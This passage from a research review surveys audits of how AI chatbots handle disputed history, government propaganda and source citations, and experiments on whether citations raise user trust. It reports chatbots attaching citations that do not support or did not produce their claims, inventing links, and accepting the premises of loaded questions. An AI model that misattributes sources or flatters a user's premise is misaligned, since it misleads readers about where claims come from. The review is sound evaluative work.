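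Even so, the best model, Kimi K3, gave both versions for only 52.4% of the questions, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 45.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 with 37.8%. These are the newest models that any of the audits name, and developers have released others since. On nearly all the remaining questions, the strongest models gave one correct version and left out the other.

How often the less common version appears on the web seems to matter most. Pan and colleagues counted the web pages that supported each version. When the less common version had one standard deviation more support, the share of answers that gave both versions was 15 percentage points higher. The share was no higher when the dominant version had more pages. The count comes from a public collection of web text rather than the models' own training data, so this is only a correlation, but individual questions fit it well. For example, 30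 of the 32 models gave both common estimates of the death toll of the 1918 influenza, 50 million and more than 100 million. None gave both of the years that sources report for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints, 1975 and 1978.

This helps explain why the audits' results differ. Newton's quarrel with Leibniz over calculus is famous, and every answer in Guey and colleagues' audit acknowledged it. A second date for a fossil find may appear on only a handful of pages. Models will probably tell a user about the other side of a well-known dispute, but the chance that they mention an obscure disagreement is about even at best.

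Leaving out a version is not always a fault, though. One question is how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. The two accepted answers, 78 and 80, differ because officials corrected the count. No informed person disputes the result, and a good answer could give only the corrected figure. Mother Teresa's two birth dates are a similar case. The better answers explained that she was born on 26 August 1910 and baptised on 27 August. The test measures memory for conflicting reports, which only partly overlap with real disputes. The 52.4% may therefore make the models look worse at reporting real disputes than they are.

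The two audits also seem to differ on the effect of reasoning. Pan and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, although it slightly lowered the share for the two smallest models in the Qwen3.5 family. When asked about Marilyn Monroe's death without reasoning, one of these gave both 4 and 5 August 1962. With reasoning, it gave only the 5th and added that no reputable source reports another date. The instructions might explain the difference. A model told to list every version may use the extra steps to look for a second one, while a model without that instruction may use them to choose a single version. Asking the same questions with and without the instruction would test this guess.

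The same answers can produce a high or a low rate of acknowledged disputes, depending on the scoring rule. *DELPHI* (2023), an early set of controversial questions, used the phrase "As an AI language model" as an indicator that an answer acknowledged controversy, because models often began with it. The phrase does not show who disagrees or why. Guey and colleagues require at least a rival's name or a statement that people dispute the credit, and Pan and colleagues require both versions in full. Rates from the three cannot be compared directly.

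A model can leave a dispute out of its answer even when retrieval has supplied both sides. *WikiContradict* (2024) gave models two Wikipedia passages that contradicted each other. All of the models struggled to write answers that reflected the conflict, especially when it was implicit. The models tested are now old.

### Events that governments deny or play down

For some events, one of two competing accounts is a distortion, and a model that presents them as equals has made a mistake. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 such events from 45 countries and regions. For each, they wrote a "factual" account based on mainstream scholarship and a "revisionist" account of the kind a government or movement has promoted. One example is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. The revisionist account calls it a small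 industrial accident.

The researchers had five small and medium-sized models write about every event in eleven formats, including a plain answer, a textbook passage, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models then judged which account each text was closer to. Under neutral prompts, the share of texts not judged closer to the factual account ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B.

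Very few of these texts endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often they left out or softened the worst facts, or gave the two accounts equal weight. Ortu and colleagues argue that softening is more dangerous than open denial, because a reader may be suspicious of a denial but has no reason to doubt a calm, professional paragraph that calls a man-made famine "agricultural difficulties".

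When the prompts asked for the revisionist version, the rates rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. One of the prompts asks for a social media post that defends a country against "false accusations". Someone who sends it wants advocacy and has already heard the accusation. The result shows that these models will readily write propaganda on request, but it is weak evidence of what they tell a person who sincerely wants to know what happened.

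Scoring answers against a single factual account is fair for Kyshtym, where nobody seriously doubts that the tank exploded and that the authorities hid it, but much less fair where historians disagree. Under the scoring rules, an answer is falsely balanced if it presents the two accounts as equally valid, or if it supplies opposing views on request without concluding which is right. One of the eleven formats asked for debate arguments, so a model could lose marks for doing what the user asked.

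If the factual account called the famine in Soviet Ukraine a genocide, a judge who had only the two accounts to compare might fail an answer that accurately said historians agree that millions died but disagree about Stalin's intent. But penalizing balance would be right for Holocaust denial. Historians could fix much of this problem by first identifying the events on which the evidence is settled and penalizing balance only on those.

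Ortu and colleagues concede that no professional historians took part in their study, that scholars still dispute many of the events, and that their scores measure closeness to a reference account rather than historical truth.

The exact rates are also uncertain for other reasons. The three judges often disagreed; one placed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral texts outside the factual group, and another placed 28% there. Some failures had nothing to do with revisionism. One vague prompt for a museum label mentioned only "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957, and the model invented a dam collapse.

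The comparison between formats is more useful, because the same judges scored all of them. They rated fact checks, structured records and textbook passages the most factual, and social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches the least. Some of the low-scoring formats are short, and some are meant to persuade or to honour, so a writer has less room or less reason to include uncomfortable facts. A model that describes an event accurately in answer to a direct question may still soften it in a speech.

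### Romanian and Nordic history

Two smaller audits cover regions where neighbouring countries or communities give different accounts of the past. For *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) consulted a professional medievalist and chose 14 statements about disputed history. They put these to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. In one part of the test, the models had to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the instructions ruled out "It depends".

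This design cannot show whether a model would tell a user that a statement is disputed, because the model is not allowed to do so. It does show how stable the answers are when the model has to take a side. In each language, 19% to 25% of the answers changed at least once when the researchers asked the same question four times. Marjanović and colleagues found the same kind of instability on disputable facts in smaller models. A user who gets one confident answer therefore cannot tell that another user may get the opposite one.

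The language of the question mattered most for statements that are part of a national story. Hungarian answers often differed from the overall majority on whether Transylvania had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. Russian answers differed even more on whether a continuous population, language and culture survived in the region after the Romans left Dacia. Answers in all four languages agreed almost completely that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. Fourteen statements are far too few to establish a general rule, but one would hope for answers like these, which vary on some of the contested questions and agree on a well-documented atrocity.

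In *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) questioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral in Finnish, Swedish and English about NATO, colonialism and the environment between August 2025 and January 2026. They let the chatbots write freely and analysed the wording of the answers instead of scoring them. When told that Finland's accession to NATO was a mistake, the chatbots called the claim subjective or political, or asked what the user thought. Some answers set out two competing histories, one in which joining was the natural end of a long development and another in which it was an abrupt break that Russia had caused.

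The chatbots responded differently to loaded questions. The researchers asked how NATO's growing presence undermines the security of Indigenous peoples, and then how it improves it. ChatGPT and Mistral largely accepted the premise of each question. DeepSeek stayed critical of NATO and sometimes gave the Chinese government's position. A user who leans one way may therefore get an answer that agrees with him, even on a subject that the same chatbot would call contested if the question were worded differently.

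Pelevina and Mervaala also noticed that answers about NATO or the oil industry mostly left out the views of the Sámi, who live in the far north of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, unless the question mentioned Indigenous peoples. Even answers about Nordic colonialism rarely included the perspective of the colonized people. Counting acknowledged disputes would not reveal these omissions, because an answer can carefully present two sides and leave out a third. Their method can uncover such gaps but cannot show how common they are.

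### A test on fresh propaganda

A system that tells users about disputes could also spread false claims that governments have planted. The best recent test of this risk covers news rather than history. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral ("did this happen?"), and the other assumed that the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

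On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as debunking a story only if it challenged the false claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

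The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories they covered, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. NPR also found that chatbots left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than a first page of ordinary search links did, while the AI summaries did so more often than the links.

All of these questions were in English, and all six chatbots came from American companies, so NPR's result does not cover other languages or chatbots from other countries. NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots on ten false pro-China claims and found that Mandarin speakers were far more likely to encounter them. It has also tested five Chinese chatbots, and warns that banks and universities in the Middle East and Europe increasingly prefer Chinese models, which could make censorship and state propaganda seem normal. NPR also describes a study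 in *Nature* in which models wrote more favourably about China's government and leaders when the questions were in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

These results may apply better to some kinds of historical denial than to others. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checking articles help a great deal once they are in a model's training data. Historians have been rebutting Holocaust denial for decades, so models should handle it better than a rumour from last month or a government's denial of a massacre that few outsiders have documented.

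We can learn little about readers by counting good and bad answers, as one answer in NPR's test shows. The researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had gone to France for medical treatment in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and warned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that the claim had not been officially confirmed. NPR did not count the answer as a debunking, but another coder might reasonably have given some credit for the warning.

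Audits can show whether an answer mentions a dispute, but not whether the person who asked would have read that far, which matters more. Nobody in an audit is reading for information. If an answer about the radio credits Marconi in its first line and mentions Popov in its last, Guey and colleagues' coders would count it as an acknowledgement, but a reader might remember only Marconi.

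## Audits of whether the sources shown support the answer

In tests from 2026, the links that leading models gave nearly always worked, and most led to a page on the right subject, but the page often did not contain the claim. The cited pages supported about 40% to 90% of the claims, depending on the system and on how researchers scored it. Even when a page supports a claim, the system may have got the claim from somewhere else, because systems attach links in several ways.

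### How a link ends up beside a claim

When a chatbot retrieves pages before it writes, a link shows a page that was part of the model's input, though the model may still have written the sentence from what it learned in training. The links are also not a full list of the input, so a page that influenced the whole answer may be missing. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, warns against treating them as a full list, based on research that separates the pages a chatbot seems to visit from those it cites.

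Other systems write the answer first and then search for pages that match it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that such links cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieval.) Readers can use the links to check a claim but not to learn where it came from, as with the references that collaborators found for Walter Ulbricht's articles.

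When a model writes a reference from its weights, a reader who looks it up will usually find out if it is invented. If the reference is real, it is harder to tell whether the claim came from it. For example, if a model without web access cites Frank's *Downfall* for a claim about the emperor, its training text probably connected the book with the subject, but the claim may have come from a forum post.

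Researchers can also search some models' training data directly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and that data. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from a particular document, but not that it did, because a phrase such as "new and most cruel bomb" probably occurs in many documents about Japan's surrender. If the model rephrased a claim it learned, the tool may find no match. A matching document may also quote the claim to refute it. Outsiders cannot use this method on models whose developers keep their training data private, including those behind the most popular chatbots.

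### Precision and recall

Researchers often score citations by precision, the share of citations that support their sentence, and recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits both measures to Liu and colleagues, who found that AI search engines frequently cited pages that did not support the claims they were cited for.

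Here is an invented answer about Japan's surrender, with five sentences and six links:

| Sentence | Links | Links that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next day. | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| On 10 August the emperor told his ministers that the war had to end. | 1 | 1 | Yes |
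| Most historians think the Soviet attack mattered more than the bombs. | 2 | 0 | No |
| Japanese officials signed the surrender on 2 September. | 0 | 0 | No |

Three of the six links support their sentence, so precision is 50%. Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%.

The last sentence is true, but it lowers recall because it cites no page. A system could raise precision to 100% by deleting every link except the one about Hiroshima, but recall would then fall to 20%, so researchers need both numbers. Neither measures whether the cited page is correct.

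The fourth sentence has a problem that is probably common in disputed history. Suppose one of its links leads to Hasegawa's essay. Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack mattered more, but he does not claim that most historians agree with him. If the sentence began "Hasegawa argues that", his essay would fully support it. A sentence about how historians are divided needs a source that surveys the field, such as Walker's review of the literature, and such surveys are much rarer.

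### Citing a page the model did not use

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the page was in the model's input, it supports the statement, and it causally affected what the model wrote. Precision and recall cover only the second condition. A citation fails the third if the model writes from its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a fetched page that contains the same fact. They call this post-rationalization.

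One audit tested whether Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, cites passages for their content. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. Researchers then took a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and asked again. A model that cites passages for their content should ignore the added words. When Command R+ repeated its statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

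*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found much lower rates. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. When the researchers copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its input. Citations switched in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the four added words, the model almost never cited the same passage for the same sentence, so the words caused the switch.

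The two studies' results differ partly because Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the original statement did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. The studies also used different models, neither of which is close to the current best, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is in today's chatbots. The test also misses some unfaithful citations, because a model would pass if it answered from its weights and then picked a page that contains the answer.

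Training a model to search well may not make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the same model that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers. None cited clearly more faithfully than the original, although the study could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

Whether the model actually used the source it cites hardly matters to someone checking the date of the Hiroshima bombing, as long as the page has the right date. It matters more for a disputed cause. A reader who sees a link to Frank may assume she is getting Frank's argument, when the model may have blended a dozen textbook versions and found Frank afterwards. She can check whether Frank agrees with the answer, but not which accounts the answer came from.

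### Tests of news answers

The best-known audits are about news. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight AI search tools. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so the task was not hard.

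When the tools could not find the article, they generally guessed instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation. The test measures whether a tool can identify a given text, not whether the tool's own sentences match the pages it cites. It is still relevant to provenance, because a link to a copy can hide who first published a claim.

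*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants answer ordinary questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them, a higher rate than for any other kind of error. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

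Gemini's figure partly reflects missing links, since 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. Gemini also tended to credit a broadcaster with a claim while linking to another source or to nothing. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began by asking the chatbot to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, which most people don't do. The 31% is a share of answers, and one answer may contain many citations, so it cannot be compared with precision or recall.

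The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but do not support it. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine links in an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but used only three of them. The others included an article on a mumps outbreak in 2012. When the German broadcaster ARD asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Perplexity attributed the words "authoritarian and illiberal" to an ARD news programme, but the cited page did not contain that description. Such a misattribution would be especially harmful in an answer about a historical dispute, because it would mislead readers about who holds which view.

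These tests ask each question once or a few times, but answers change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes citing good sources, expressing uncertainty and separating fact from opinion. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. It also reports that the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources, and that several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

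The cited pages may also change from day to day. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* notes that the main work on citation quality did not examine whether a system cites the same pages when someone repeats a question. If the pages do change, one person who asks why Japan surrendered may get links to Frank and another to Hasegawa.

### The latest figures

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of recent models. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had 14 models search the web and write reports on research questions, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claims beside it. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5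 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims. All three companies have released newer models since.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. The scoring may exaggerate the fall, though, because it counts a link at the end of a passage as a citation for every unlinked sentence before it, including any that the link was not meant to cover. Reports that draw on more searches may also be longer and contain more such sentences.

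Results for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, vary widely. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports that about 11% of these claims lacked sufficient support. But in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an October audit of 3,474 overviews on medical questions, the cited pages supported only 47% of the statements the researchers could check.

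The subject may explain part of this difference, since medical statements often include details that a general page leaves out. The standard of support also matters. The larger audit had a separate category for claims that a page implied but did not state, and it did not count these as failures. The medical audit used the program HallOumi, which estimates the probability that a text supports a statement. A stricter checker would produce a lower figure from the same overviews.

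The result also depends on which statements are counted. The 47% from the medical audit excludes 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Including them lowers the share of factual statements with a supporting citation to about 33%. This figure is closer to recall and better describes what a reader finds when checking a whole answer. It still excludes 2,618 statements that the researchers could not classify because at least one cited page was unreadable.

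Most of these figures also depend on one model judging another's citations. In the larger audit of Google's overviews, human reviewers agreed with the automatic checker on 98 of 100 verdicts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found much weaker results on a deliberately difficult set in which only 18% of citations supported their claim. The best of the eight models tested as judges scored 0.75 on F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. Judges are least reliable on subtle cases, which are common in disputed history. For example, a page may report an argument without endorsing it.

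Results also vary across other benchmarks, so no single number describes how well AI systems cite sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark that put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. Readers can reasonably expect a link to open, but they should not assume that the page contains the claim.

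### When all the links agree

None of these audits was designed to test disputed history, and an answer could score perfectly on them while omitting one side of a dispute. For example, an answer could credit the atomic bomb with ending the war, link every sentence to a supporting passage by Asada or Frank, and never mention Hasegawa's opposing argument. Its precision and recall would both be 100%, because each measure compares a sentence only with the pages cited for it.

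The EBU's audit includes a real example of the same kind. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president of Russia, and Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. The journalist who rated the answer objected that these pages leave out the two constitutional changes that made such a long presidency possible. Such an answer could give the reader the Russian government's version even if every date in it were correct and properly sourced.

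Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* suggests that chatbots commonly cite government sources. About 15% of the chatbot answers in its test cited at least one foreign outlet under state control. The share was 35% for questions about foreign policy, and reached 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. The test included more than 3,100 questions put to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

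Citing a state outlet can be appropriate. A Chinese government newspaper, for example, is a good source for what the Chinese government claims, provided the answer attributes the claim to the government. A chatbot can also reject claims it retrieves. In NPR's test, chatbots with web access debunked most of the foreign propaganda they were asked about. The figures show that readers will often encounter state sources, so answers need to identify them.

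Sources can also come from the wrong country for the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting in six regions. The best chatbot answered about 95% of the questions correctly, but the chatbots did worst on Hindi news, where they often retrieved English-language pages such as Wikipedia instead of local reporting. If the same happens with history, a person who asks in Hindi about the partition of India may get an answer based mostly on English-language accounts, even if its links support every sentence.

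A narrow set of pages can also mislead by what it leaves out. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. A model that made this mistake with history could treat the lack of any mention of a massacre in one country's sources as evidence that it never happened.

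More links do not solve the problem. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, cites more sources than Wikipedia. But *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that only 7.7% of its citations are to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable, compared with 12.7% on Wikipedia. About 5.5% of its articles cite at least one source that Wikipedia has blacklisted, nine times Wikipedia's own rate. Wikipedia naturally does well by its own editors' standards, and most citations on both sites fall outside these categories. The figures also do not show whether Grokipedia's history articles depend on a single national or ideological tradition, because a reliable book can still give only one side.

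Before testing a chatbot, auditors could ask historians to list the main positions on each question, along with the witnesses and documents behind them. The auditors could then record which of these the cited pages cover. Ten links that all go back to Sakomizu's testimony about the cabinet meeting of 7 August would count as one source.

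## Experiments and usage records on whether sources change trust and get checked

Readers can notice problems like these only if they open the links, and most people don't. In March 2025, Americans who saw an AI summary above their Google results clicked one of its sources on about 1% of visits. Links can still affect people who ignore them, because an answer with sources looks researched. In experiments, references made people trust answers slightly more, and readers who did not check them had little way to tell good references from bad ones.

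### The same answers with different displays

The best evidence on trust comes from *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025). Li and Aral collected Google's AI answers to nine questions in January 2024 and showed them that spring to 4,927 American adults who roughly matched the country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Five questions were about policy debates, such as whether gun control increases or reduces crime and whether immigration takes jobs from citizens or creates them. The others were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the harms of climate change.

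Only the display of each answer changed between groups. One group saw a plain AI answer. Other groups saw it with references, with coloured highlighting, with a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful, or after an explanation of how AI search works. A final group saw the same text laid out as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not written it.

Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each group differed from the group that saw the plain AI answer.

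| Display | Trust (1–7) | Willingness to share (1–7) | Seconds on the page | Clicks on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 | +0.33 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 | −0.41 |
| Helpfulness figure | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.7 | −0.43 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.3 | −0.44 |
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 | −0.57 |

References raised trust by 0.09 points, as if one participant in eleven had raised her score by a full point and the rest had not changed theirs. The effect is small but probably real. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times, a difference this large appeared in only 3% of the reshuffles. A difference as large as the gap in trust between the AI answer and the ordinary search result appeared in 27%. Simply learning that AI wrote a text may therefore not affect trust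 much, although it did make people less willing to share it.

The helpfulness figures, presented as statistics about other users, were random numbers. Participants trusted an answer 0.21 points less when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%, a larger difference than references made.

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", but they tested this by replacing only one link in each answer. For five questions the new link was broken, and for two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower than with valid links, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants showed no clear reaction to one bad link, but they might still react to an answer whose references were all invented.

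When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's system included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". This was one of only three questions on which references significantly raised trust.

Participants who saw references also spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks per page, on average. That would fit with opening a link on about a third of the pages, but the count includes clicks on the rating questions, so it does not show exactly how often people opened one. The difference shrank as participants worked through the nine questions. Li and Aral found no sign that people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer or the later ones less.

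### Marking doubtful claims in colour

Li and Aral describe the coloured highlighting as a display of the model's confidence, but they added the colours by hand. They used green for statements with valid references and orange for statements that conflicted with other evidence online. They told participants that orange meant Google had found content that probably differed from the statement, or had found nothing relevant. Orange was therefore closer to a "disputed" label than to a measure of the model's confidence.

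Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Li and Aral report that trust fell both when an answer had only orange marks and when it had both colours, but their own estimates suggest that nearly all the fall came from answers with only orange. Participants trusted those answers 0.34 points less than answers with both colours. If they saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while both colours together hardly changed it. Nobody saw an answer with only green marks, so the experiment cannot show that marking high confidence lowers trust.

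Lower trust may have been the right response, since the orange statements conflicted with other evidence. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell whether they doubted only the orange statements or the whole answer.

People spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, and even less time when all the marks were orange. They also clicked less, but clicks fell by about as much in the groups that saw a helpfulness figure or an explanation, so the colours may not be the reason. The highlighted answers had no references, so participants could not open a source to see what the conflicting evidence was.

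### Topics on which people have already taken sides

Of the topics in the experiment, gun control and immigration most resemble disputed history, because people argue about causes and many have taken a side before they start reading. Neither references nor highlighting had a significant effect on trust for either topic.

The experiment was too small to show that sources do not sway readers on disputed questions. With about 800 people in each group, an effect of 0.09 points on a single question would reach statistical significance only about one time in three. References had a significant effect on three of the nine questions, which is roughly what one would expect if they worked equally well on all nine. A separate test did suggest that the effect varies by topic, but dispute may not be the reason, since one of those three questions, whether civilian oversight of the police leads to more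 or less crime, is itself a policy debate.

For *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), researchers set up versions of ChatGPT with liberal, moderate and conservative views and asked them about six divisive political subjects, including gun laws, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Each participant saw six screenshots of answers, half of them with citations.

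The analysis covered the 66 participants who called themselves liberal or conservative. Citations made no significant difference to their trust, whether an answer agreed or disagreed with their politics. But on a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot's competence about half a point higher, and its morality nearly a full point higher, when it agreed with their politics than when it disagreed.

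The study had sixty-six participants, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found, and they saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the links. But if citations could make up for an unwelcome opinion, the effect would probably have been large enough for the researchers to notice.

Participants trusted the moderate answers about as much as answers that agreed with their own views. The researchers suggest that an answer giving reasons on both sides can satisfy people with different views. If this holds for history, a chatbot could give both Frank's and Hasegawa's explanations of Japan's surrender without losing the trust of a reader who prefers one of them.

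### Questions that people chose themselves

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues describe an experiment from March 2024 in which 303 participants each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as small numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. Some participants got links that Google returned for the text of the answer, which the researchers counted as valid. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

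Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so people seem to respond more to whether there is a citation than to how many there are. These results are less certain than they look, because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten of them.

Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower on trust than answers with valid ones, and only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they do not report a direct test of random citations against none across all answers, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

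The two experiments therefore seem to conflict on whether bad references lower trust in an answer. Ding and colleagues replaced every link, while Li and Aral replaced only one, which may explain part of the difference. But some of the 0.27-point gap in Ding's experiment is probably an accidental difference between the 87 people who got random links and the 110 who got valid ones. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%), and in the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. For checking alone to lower the average by 0.27 points, people who checked a random citation would have had to cut their rating by almost three points, yet they still gave those answers an average of 7.55. If the gap is partly accidental, the results conflict less than they seem to.

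Citations also helped more in Ding's experiment than in Li and Aral's, even after allowing for Ding's longer scale. This may be because Ding's participants chose their own questions, and many probably asked about everyday facts, while Li and Aral's had to read about public policy. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers to political questions about 0.3 points more than other answers. They suggest that people tend to phrase such questions in a way that invites agreement. This is plausible, because Pelevina and Mervaala saw chatbots accept the premises of loaded questions about NATO. It would be a problem for history too, since someone who asks why the bomb was unnecessary may get an answer that agrees with her and trust it more for that reason.

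### How often people open the sources

Even the 9.77% figure overstates how often Ding's participants read a source, because moving a mouse over a citation number shows only a web address. Participants given five citations were more likely to check than those given one. Those who checked gave lower ratings, but this does not show that checking lowers trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Participants who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

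Records of real searches show even less checking. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let software track it. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

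People also clicked on ordinary results less often when Google showed an overview, doing so on 8% of visits with one and 15% of visits without. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview and 16% of those without. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's habits and for the length and form of the search. The overviews still may not have caused the differences, because Google may show overviews for questions that need less reading.

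According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which covers the same data, 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, so a lack of links was not the problem. Pew also found that 60% of searches beginning with a word such as "who", "when" or "why" produced a summary. Many people type historical questions in that form.

The 1% figure has some weaknesses. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources, and they collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. The figure also covers every kind of search, including many whose answers nobody would bother to check. Someone with a serious question about the past may well open more links than someone with a casual one. But unlike the experiments, these records show what people do when nobody has asked them to judge an answer.

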